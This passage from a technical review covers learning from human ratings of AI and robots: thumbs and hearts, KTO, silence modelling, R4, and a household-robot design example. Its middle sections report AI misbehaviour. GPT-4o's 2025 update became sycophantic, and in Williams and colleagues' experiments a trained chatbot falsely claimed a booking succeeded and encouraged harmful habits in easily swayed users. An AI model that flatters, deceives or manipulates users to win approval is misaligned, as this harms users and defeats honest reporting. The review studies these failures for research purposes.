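They used the thumbs-up and reply predictions in *rejection sampling* instead. In this method, a model writes several candidate replies to a real prompt, reward models score them, and the best one joins the training data if its score is high enough. The user predictions supplemented the score from the annotators' comparisons in the ranking. This method limits how far training can push the chatbot toward replies that earn a thumbs-up, because it learns only from replies that an existing model already tends to write. The heart study differs in degree. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies at each step, but they repeated this over about 10,000 steps with a fixed weight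 on hearts.

#### Comparisons can be over-optimised too

Chatbots can also exploit reward models trained on annotators' pairwise preferences, as the twelfth version of the character model shows. In 70.7 per cent of comparisons, Nie and colleagues' reward model for user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's, compared with the usual 50 to 65 per cent. But the reward model for internal test conversations scored them higher in only 43.7 per cent, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent in the A/B test. Because both reward models were trained on annotators' preferences, neither voluntary reactions nor a two-button format caused the failure. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat anything above 65 per cent as a warning.

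The reward model doesn't always cause a chatbot's bad habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered people and also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

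OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

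The available evidence doesn't establish that thumbs caused the problem. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, but it calls this an early assessment. Neither of its accounts includes a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much the thumbs contributed.

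It is clearer why testing didn't stop the release. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs, among other things. If thumbs favour agreeable answers, training on them makes the chatbot more agreeable, which then appears as an improvement in the A/B tests, so they can't reveal the bias.

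After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That last change is difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, long-term outcomes such as whether a user comes back are much harder to predict from individual replies.

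### Approval that comes before the consequences

Most people press a thumb soon after reading a reply, before they know how the advice turned out. To see whether this matters in the Claude ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to flag conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort someone's view of reality, make value judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

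The researchers also looked for conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened. When users had apparently adopted a false belief with the chatbot's encouragement, approval was still above average. When they had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, approval was well below average, and many said they regretted it. People can apparently use a thumb to report a harm they have noticed, but someone who still believes a false story has no reason to give a thumbs down.

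The comparison has a weakness, because Sharma and colleagues identified the second group partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give fewer thumbs up. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

A separate test suggests that a broader reward can avoid some of this bias. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model didn't favour disempowering replies the way the raw thumbs seemed to, but it didn't reliably avoid them either.

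### KTO: learning from unpaired labels

Thumbs don't fit the usual training methods for chatbots, which need two replies to the same prompt. A user normally sees one reply and gives it one thumb. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a method for this kind of data. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, and it needs only a prompt, a reply and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable".

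The method first measures how much training has changed the probability of a reply y to a prompt x:

r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before. The method then compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), the values it tries to maximise are

value of a desirable reply = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

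value of an undesirable reply = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

A desirable reply gains value as it becomes more probable relative to the reference point, and an undesirable one gains value as it becomes less probable. The curve is steepest where r equals z₀ and flattens in both directions. With β at 0.1, a reply with r 50 above or below z₀ has about 1/38 as much influence on the next update as one with r equal to z₀. KTO therefore mostly ignores a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but it can also keep the model from learning from a correct label that is hard to fit.

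The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for having more of one label than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If 93 per cent of thumbs are positive, as among the prompted people in the virtual-reality experiment, each thumbs down should count as much as about 9 to 13 thumbs up. If 0.1 per cent of replies get hearts and the rest are treated as undesirable, each heart would have to count as much as 1,000 or more replies without one, so a few accidental taps would have a lot of influence.

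KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that trains directly on pairs, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In most of these tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels by splitting pairs and marking the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They also tried keeping only one reply per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. The resulting model beat a reference answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so this is best read as a tie, but matching DPO with so much less data is still impressive.

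This is good evidence that a chatbot can learn from two-value labels, but those labels came from comparisons that someone had asked for, so it is not evidence about thumbs that users give voluntarily.

### When a few users reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used repeated rounds of KTO to find out what happens when users approve of the wrong things. Language models simulated the users and their feedback. The chatbot being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

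In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to disapprove when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

In another task, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show this. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

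The experiment shows how little bad feedback is needed if the chatbot can tell who is giving it. It doesn't show how common gameable users are, since Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react. The gameable users' background details also implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so they may have been easier to identify than real vulnerable people. In early tests, Williams and colleagues found similar results with a different training method, and they attribute the results to the feedback rather than to KTO.

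### Feedback in users' own words

People also react to chatbots by typing that an answer is wrong, rephrasing the request or, occasionally, offering praise. This feedback is also voluntary, but it is mostly negative, unlike the thumbs in the virtual-reality study. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82 per cent had no explicit feedback and 17 per cent were negative, which leaves about 1 per cent for praise. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 of WildChat's longer conversations and of satisfaction in 5,447. A dissatisfied person has to say something to get a better answer, while a satisfied one can just leave or move on. The balance of approval and disapproval therefore depends heavily on how people give feedback, and the positive bias found in laboratory teaching doesn't carry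 over to every channel.

The rare praise isn't always deserved. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that some users praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. In both collections they studied, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. *WildReward* also describes users criticising a chatbot for correctly refusing a sensitive question.

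Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two small models on whether each piece of feedback was positive or negative, with mixed results. On a benchmark of difficult real requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from one collection and to 24.3 with feedback from the other. The second model's score rose from −19.0 to −18.8 and 11.7, respectively. Training the second model on a stronger model's answers to random prompts produced much higher scores, 49.0 and 56.2.

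Some of this noise came from the labelling rather than the users. A language model classified each message as positive, negative or no feedback, and when Liu and colleagues compared its labels with their own for whole conversations, only 55 per cent of messages matched. A button doesn't need this step, because it directly records whether the person voted up or down.

Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model use users' criticism to rewrite the answers they had criticised. A reward model preferred these rewrites to new answers written without the criticism only 48 per cent of the time. When the reward model wasn't given the criticism, this fell to 19 per cent.

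Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, then gave two models different amounts of feedback and asked them to improve the answers. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
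| Only that there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Saying only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs down conveys, gave roughly a third of the benefit of full instructions. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined cases where the larger model had fixed the error only with full feedback, a strong judge model preferred the corrected answer just 54.6 per cent of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, the figure was 34 per cent. The real cases are weaker evidence because human checks agreed poorly with the automatic test of whether a problem had been fixed (kappa 0.24).

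This makes Liu and colleagues' negative result less convincing, at least where a model did the judging. It doesn't show that training on real thumbs ratings works, because the models revised one answer at a time without any training, and the complaint was always justified in the planted cases.

### Which problems come from having only two values?

Most of these failures would remain if a chatbot replaced its thumb or heart with a voluntary five-star button, so the crudeness of the signal is not their main cause.

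| Problem | Main cause | Would voluntary stars have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good reply and an excellent one get the same reaction | Two values | Less often |
| Goodbyes attract more reactions than explanations | Users choose when to react | Yes |
| Silence could mean anything | Users choose whether to react | Yes |
| People approve of advice before it goes wrong | Short horizon | Yes |
| The chatbot learns flattery or needless goodbyes | Optimising an imperfect reward | Yes |

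Han and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes close to isolating how much accuracy is lost by using two-value labels instead of paired comparisons. They took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3 per cent less accurate at predicting new comparisons than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the amount of data grew. The experiment did not test the main problem with hearts, which is that the labels depend on users choosing to react. It also did not compare two-value labels with star ratings.

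Star ratings could still help a little. If people gave a pleasant goodbye three stars and an excellent explanation five, the reward model could learn that the explanation was better, as long as enough people rated explanations. But a customer who wrongly believes a chatbot has booked their flight will probably give it five stars. And if choosing a number takes more thought than tapping a heart, fewer people may leave ratings, and those who do could be even less typical of users overall.

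## Designing the reward channel

Designing a reward channel requires six choices, and the evidence for them is uneven. In the table, "tested" means an experiment with human teachers compared the option with an alternative. "Inferred" means the option follows from results on a related problem, and "untested" means nobody appears to have tried it.

| Choice | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
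| Question | Ask for the quantity the algorithm assumes | Tested for pairwise preferences, inferred for ratings |
| Responses | Start with about five labelled levels | Inferred |
| Silence | Estimate what it means for each teacher | Tested on one simple task |
| Correction | Measure each teacher against the same fixed clips | Inferred |
| Algorithm | Use the order of the ratings, not the distances between them | Tested with eight people |
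| Checks | Repeat clips throughout training | Untested as a running check |
| Checks | Show teachers the agent's performance | Tested, with an unclear effect on the agent |

### Asking the right question

TAMER, COACH and policy shaping each assume that people are answering a different question. A builder could ask "How good was that move, counting what it leads to?" for TAMER, "Was that better or worse than what the robot usually does?" for COACH, and "Was that the right move?" for policy shaping.

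In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether a builder can change how people judge without changing what they want. In their example, a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. The vehicle may collect more points in one short clip but make better decisions on the way to the goal in another. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with more points. Others assume that they prefer the one with less *regret*, the amount by which the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

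Training people to judge in one of these ways brought their choices close to the intended rule. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, those trained on one of the rules no longer followed it, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the process had tired them. These results concern pairwise preferences, but wording probably matters for ratings too, as the gap between the quality and progress scores for the tea-making robot suggests.

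### Choosing the responses

People seem to want more than two levels when they can choose their own scale. In the human study from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated clips of simulated robots and could use any number of levels from 2 upwards. They used between 4 and 12, and the average was between 6 and 7. Seven of the eight worked in computing, so other people might choose differently.

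This fits the film ratings, where the estimated information rose with the number of levels up to six, but not beyond. A builder can also convert five-level ratings to thumbs later, but not the reverse.

A "can't tell" button is easy to add. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites evidence that letting people reject a comparison can reduce noise. It is only an inference that the same holds for ratings, but the button would at least help distinguish people who are unsure from people who aren't paying attention.

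### What silence means

Teachers differ in how often they praise correct actions and punish incorrect ones. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe four strategies, based on whether a teacher responds to more than half of the actions of each kind. A *balanced* teacher responds to both kinds and an *inactive* teacher to neither. A *reward-focused* teacher mostly responds to correct actions, and a *punishment-focused* teacher mostly to incorrect ones.

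Their model has three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent about one that seems incorrect with probability μ₋. Then

P(silence | action is right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | action is wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

and Bayes' rule updates the learner's belief:

P(action is right | response) ∝ P(response | action is right) × P(action is right)

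Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions, exactly one of which is correct, and it starts with a 25 per cent belief in each. It runs left and the teacher says nothing. The table uses an ε of 0.1.

| Teacher | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence), if left is right | P(silence), if left is wrong | Belief in left after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 7% |
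| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 60% |

Explicit praise would raise the belief to 75 per cent and explicit punishment would lower it to 4 per cent, whatever the teacher's strategy. So silence from this reward-focused teacher is nearly as informative as a punishment. Silence about a chatbot's reply gives almost no information when only one satisfied user in 1,000 presses the heart.

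A builder rarely knows the strategy in advance. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL estimates it from the situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. For each situation, it then picks the action with the highest score:

score = α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × silences

The first term is the same vote count that policy shaping uses. The weight β is negative if the teacher seems reward-focused, positive if they seem punishment-focused and near zero if they seem balanced. With the reward-focused numbers in the table, one silence counts as about 0.7 of a disapproval.

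#### Tests with dog trainers and students

Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around a field. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL, a simpler version of the algorithm, learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that scored feedback as +1 or −1 and averaged it. This suggests that treating feedback as a fallible label worked better than treating it as a number. It doesn't show that modelling silence helps, because SABL ignored silence, assuming that teachers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions.

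The second study tested the model of silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent, a significant difference. Only 26 people finished training a dog, and they came from dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common advice. The benefit appeared late because I-SABL needs enough explicit feedback to infer the trainer's strategy before it can interpret silence.

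The gain would probably be smaller with other teachers. Across the two volunteer studies, 55 per cent of sessions were reward-focused and 41 per cent balanced. In three later studies on Mechanical Turk, only 11 per cent were reward-focused and 86 per cent balanced. But estimating the strategy seems to do little harm when the teacher is balanced. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues) found that I-SABL compared well with SABL even when the simulated teachers were balanced.

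The model also assumes that a teacher's strategy stays the same. In the first volunteer study, teachers changed strategy halfway through about 15 per cent of sessions, most often from just rewarding to both rewarding and punishing.

#### Telling teachers what silence means

A simpler approach is to tell teachers how the learner will interpret silence, but this can backfire. Cederborg and colleagues told 13 of their Pac-Man teachers that the learner would take silence as approval, and another 13 that it would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. Feedback from the first group trained worse learners than feedback given without a rule (447 points against 462 on one board and 371 against 413 on the other). The second group's rule made almost no difference.

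Cederborg and colleagues also tried different ways of interpreting the same feedback. Counting silence as approval worked best, even for teachers who had been told that it meant disapproval. This may be due more to the clips than to the teachers. The recorded play was much better than random, so treating every unjudged action as good mostly teaches the learner to copy the player. Labelling every action "good" also beat labelling every action "bad", and the researchers caution that the result may not hold in other tasks. An agent that starts with random behaviour could well need silence to count as disapproval.

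### Correcting the answers

Subtracting a teacher's overall average rating can erase real improvement, so a safer baseline is the teacher's average for a few fixed clips that everyone rates several times. The study of AI research ideas used one unchanged control this way, but it was too noisy to show much. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on ratings corrected like this.

If no clips are repeated, a builder can use STEADY, which adapts the threshold between good and bad to each person, or Pref-GUIDE, which compares only ratings given within a few seconds of each other. Both have been tested with human feedback, but neither can distinguish a stricter teacher from a worse agent.

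### R4: learning from the order of the ratings

Once the answers are corrected, the algorithm still has to decide how much meaning to give the numbers. R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, uses only their order. It trains a reward model in four steps:

1. It draws one clip from each rating class.
2. It adds up the rewards that the model predicts over each clip, with later rewards counting for less.
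3. It ranks the clips by these totals, with 0 for the lowest.
4. It compares the ranks with the person's ratings, also numbered from 0, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and training pushes the first clip's predicted reward up and the third's down.

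A reward model can't be trained by small steps on ordinary ranks, because a slight change in the predicted rewards usually leaves the ranks unchanged. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the predictions. For predicted reward totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the method gives soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

White and colleagues' rating method pulls the predicted reward of every clip in a class towards the middle of that class's range. R4 lets two clips rated "good" have quite different predicted rewards, as long as both rank above the clips rated "ok", and it needs no boundaries between classes. With only two classes, R4 amounts to comparing an approved clip with a disapproved one.

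#### Results with people and simulated teachers

In the human study, seven people rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged hopping robot. The researchers trained a separate reward model on 100 ratings from each person. The arm's average return was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with White and colleagues' older method (closer to zero is better). The hopper averaged 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. Both differences are significant, though the groups are tiny.

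R4 also tolerated noisy labels better than the older method in a simulated pendulum task. It did about as well with 80 per cent of the labels moved up or down by one class as the older method did with 10 per cent moved.

Rating classes that change during training have been tested only with simulated teachers. For a walking robot, the simulated teacher divided returns below 100 into eight classes for its first 40 ratings and into three classes after that. R4 learned significantly faster than all four rival methods on three of six tasks and finished with higher returns on four. The researchers did not report a run with the classes held fixed, so the changing classes may have contributed little to these results.

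R4's guarantees assume ratings without errors, but it can still learn the right order from noisy ratings if better clips get higher ratings on average. In practice, some people put only one clip in a class. Because every update draws from every class, every update includes that clip, and misrating it could do a lot of harm. R4 also pools early and late ratings, so drift in the ratings can put clips in the wrong order.

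With any reward model, a short horizon or a task that continues after success limits the damage from positive cycles. If the channel also includes voluntary user reactions, they should carry little weight or only help rank candidate answers.

### Showing teachers how the agent is doing

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues tested two displays with 51 people who trained a Tetris agent over up to seven days. One group saw a bar showing the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the board looked unlike any that had already received feedback. Another saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. A control group saw neither.

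| Display | Feedback compared with control | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |
| Performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |

Both displays significantly increased the amount of feedback, but neither significantly changed the agent's score. The uncertainty display may even have done harm. Li and colleagues suspect that people who saw it tried to shrink the uncertainty bar instead of improving the agent's play, and they found that this group gave a lot of feedback on oddly shaped stacks that good play would avoid.

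A performance display is probably the better of the two, but it requires a score, and a builder who already had a good score for a household robot would have less need of teachers. The display might also make teachers stricter as the score rises. Nobody has tested this, but one way to do so would be to show teachers the same clips more than once.

### A worked design for a household robot

Metz and colleagues use the example of a household robot that has to learn its new owners' preferences, such as where to put things away. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol each judge 100 short clips of a robot tidying their kitchen, 300 judgements in total. All the figures in this design are illustrative and come from the earlier model, in which quality runs from 0 to 1, the threshold for a thumbs up is 0.5 and the noise is 0.2.

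The builder is considering thumbs, a five-level scale labelled from "very bad" to "very good", and thumbs with an optional "strongly" button that doubles a thumb's value. Suppose people feel strongly when a clip seems better than 0.8 or worse than 0.2. The table shows how many judgements it takes to tell apart two ways of stacking plates whose qualities are 0.7 and 0.6, at the same error rates as before.

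| Format | Judgements per way of stacking |
|---|---|
| Thumbs | 121 |
| Thumbs, "strongly" pressed half the time it applies | 99 |
| Thumbs, "strongly" pressed every time it applies | 81 |
| Five levels | 72 |

The optional button makes silence ambiguous again, because a teacher who gives a plain thumbs up may approve only mildly or may not bother with the extra press. If only Ben uses it, his opinions also count for more than Ana's and Carol's. The five-level scale avoids both problems, so the builder starts with that.

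#### Setting aside repeats

The builder picks five clips, mostly of middling quality, and shows each one to every teacher four times. This takes 20 of each person's 100 judgements and leaves 240 in total for new behaviour. Judging the plates alone would use all 240 with thumbs, but only 144 with a five-level scale. Large differences take few judgements to detect in any format. For example, separating qualities of 0.6 and 0.2 takes only about six thumbs for each.

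Teachers may recognise a clip by its fourth showing and repeat their earlier answer from memory. Cederborg and colleagues flipped the repeated videos left to right to disguise them. The builder can do the same, spread the showings through the session, and vary the clip that comes before each one.

#### Estimating offset and drift

Each person gives ten ratings of the repeated clips in each half of the session. Suppose the averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, are as follows.

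| Teacher | First half | Second half | Offset from the group | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Ben | 4.2 | 4.1 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Carol | 3.0 | 2.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

With this much noise, a change between halves has to exceed about 0.7 levels to be statistically significant, so only Carol has clearly drifted. The builder subtracts each rater's average from their ratings, using the whole session for Ana and Ben and each half separately for Carol. A 4 from Ben becomes −0.15, and a 3 from Carol becomes 0 in the first half and +0.9 in the second.

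Thumbs would give a rougher estimate. With ten thumbs in each half, the approval rate would have to fall by about 44 percentage points before the builder could call it drift, for example from eight approvals in ten to three. Detecting drift with thumbs therefore requires a larger change in standards than detecting it with the scale, even when the repeated clips sit right at the threshold.

#### When to switch format

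Before collecting any data, the builder should write down the rules for switching formats, because it is easy to justify the preferred format afterwards.

- If one teacher's ratings of the same clip have a standard deviation of more than about one level, after allowing for drift, try thumbs. The scale should give about 0.8. At about 1.0, thumbs would separate the two ways of stacking plates just as quickly, provided that the noise in people's thumbs is still 0.2. The 60 repeated ratings measure this figure to within about 10 per cent, so 1.05 shouldn't settle the matter.
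- If the builder has switched to thumbs and more than 90 per cent of them are positive, look at the repeated clips. If their approval rate hasn't changed, the robot has probably outgrown the threshold. A stricter question or a return to five levels would then tell the builder more.
- If teachers press "strongly" on fewer than one thumb in ten, remove the button.

The cut-offs of 90 per cent and one in ten are judgement calls. The figure of 0.2 for the noise in thumbs ratings is an assumption, so a switch to thumbs also needs its own repeated clips to measure that noise.

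### Costs and objections

Repeats use up feedback, which matters when it is scarce. In this design they take a fifth of the available feedback, and a drift of half a level in one person's ratings is still too small to detect with them. For a single short session with one teacher, the builder might reasonably skip repeats and use Pref-GUIDE's short windows. Repeats are more useful when training lasts for weeks or when teachers come and go.

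A more serious objection is that subtracting an offset can erase a real difference in values. Carol may give low ratings because she is a severe judge, or because she doesn't want a robot handling her grandmother's plates at all, and the correction treats both cases alike. A possible but untested safeguard is to include a clip in which the robot does nothing. If Carol rates most of the robot's actions below doing nothing, the builder should keep that information and talk to her. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a language project in which the researchers agreed with hired raters on 38 per cent of one set of judgements and with each other on about 60 per cent of a small sample. When people disagree this much, averaging three people's corrected ratings can produce a robot that none of them wants.

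Consistent ratings can also reward the wrong thing. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a case in which people judged an agent from flat video and couldn't see depth, so the agent could earn approval for behaviour that only looked right. Ana, Ben and Carol could likewise agree, on every repeat, that a plate is safely on the shelf when it is balanced on the edge. Repeating clips can't reveal this error. To find it, the builder would need a second camera angle or a later check for broken plates.
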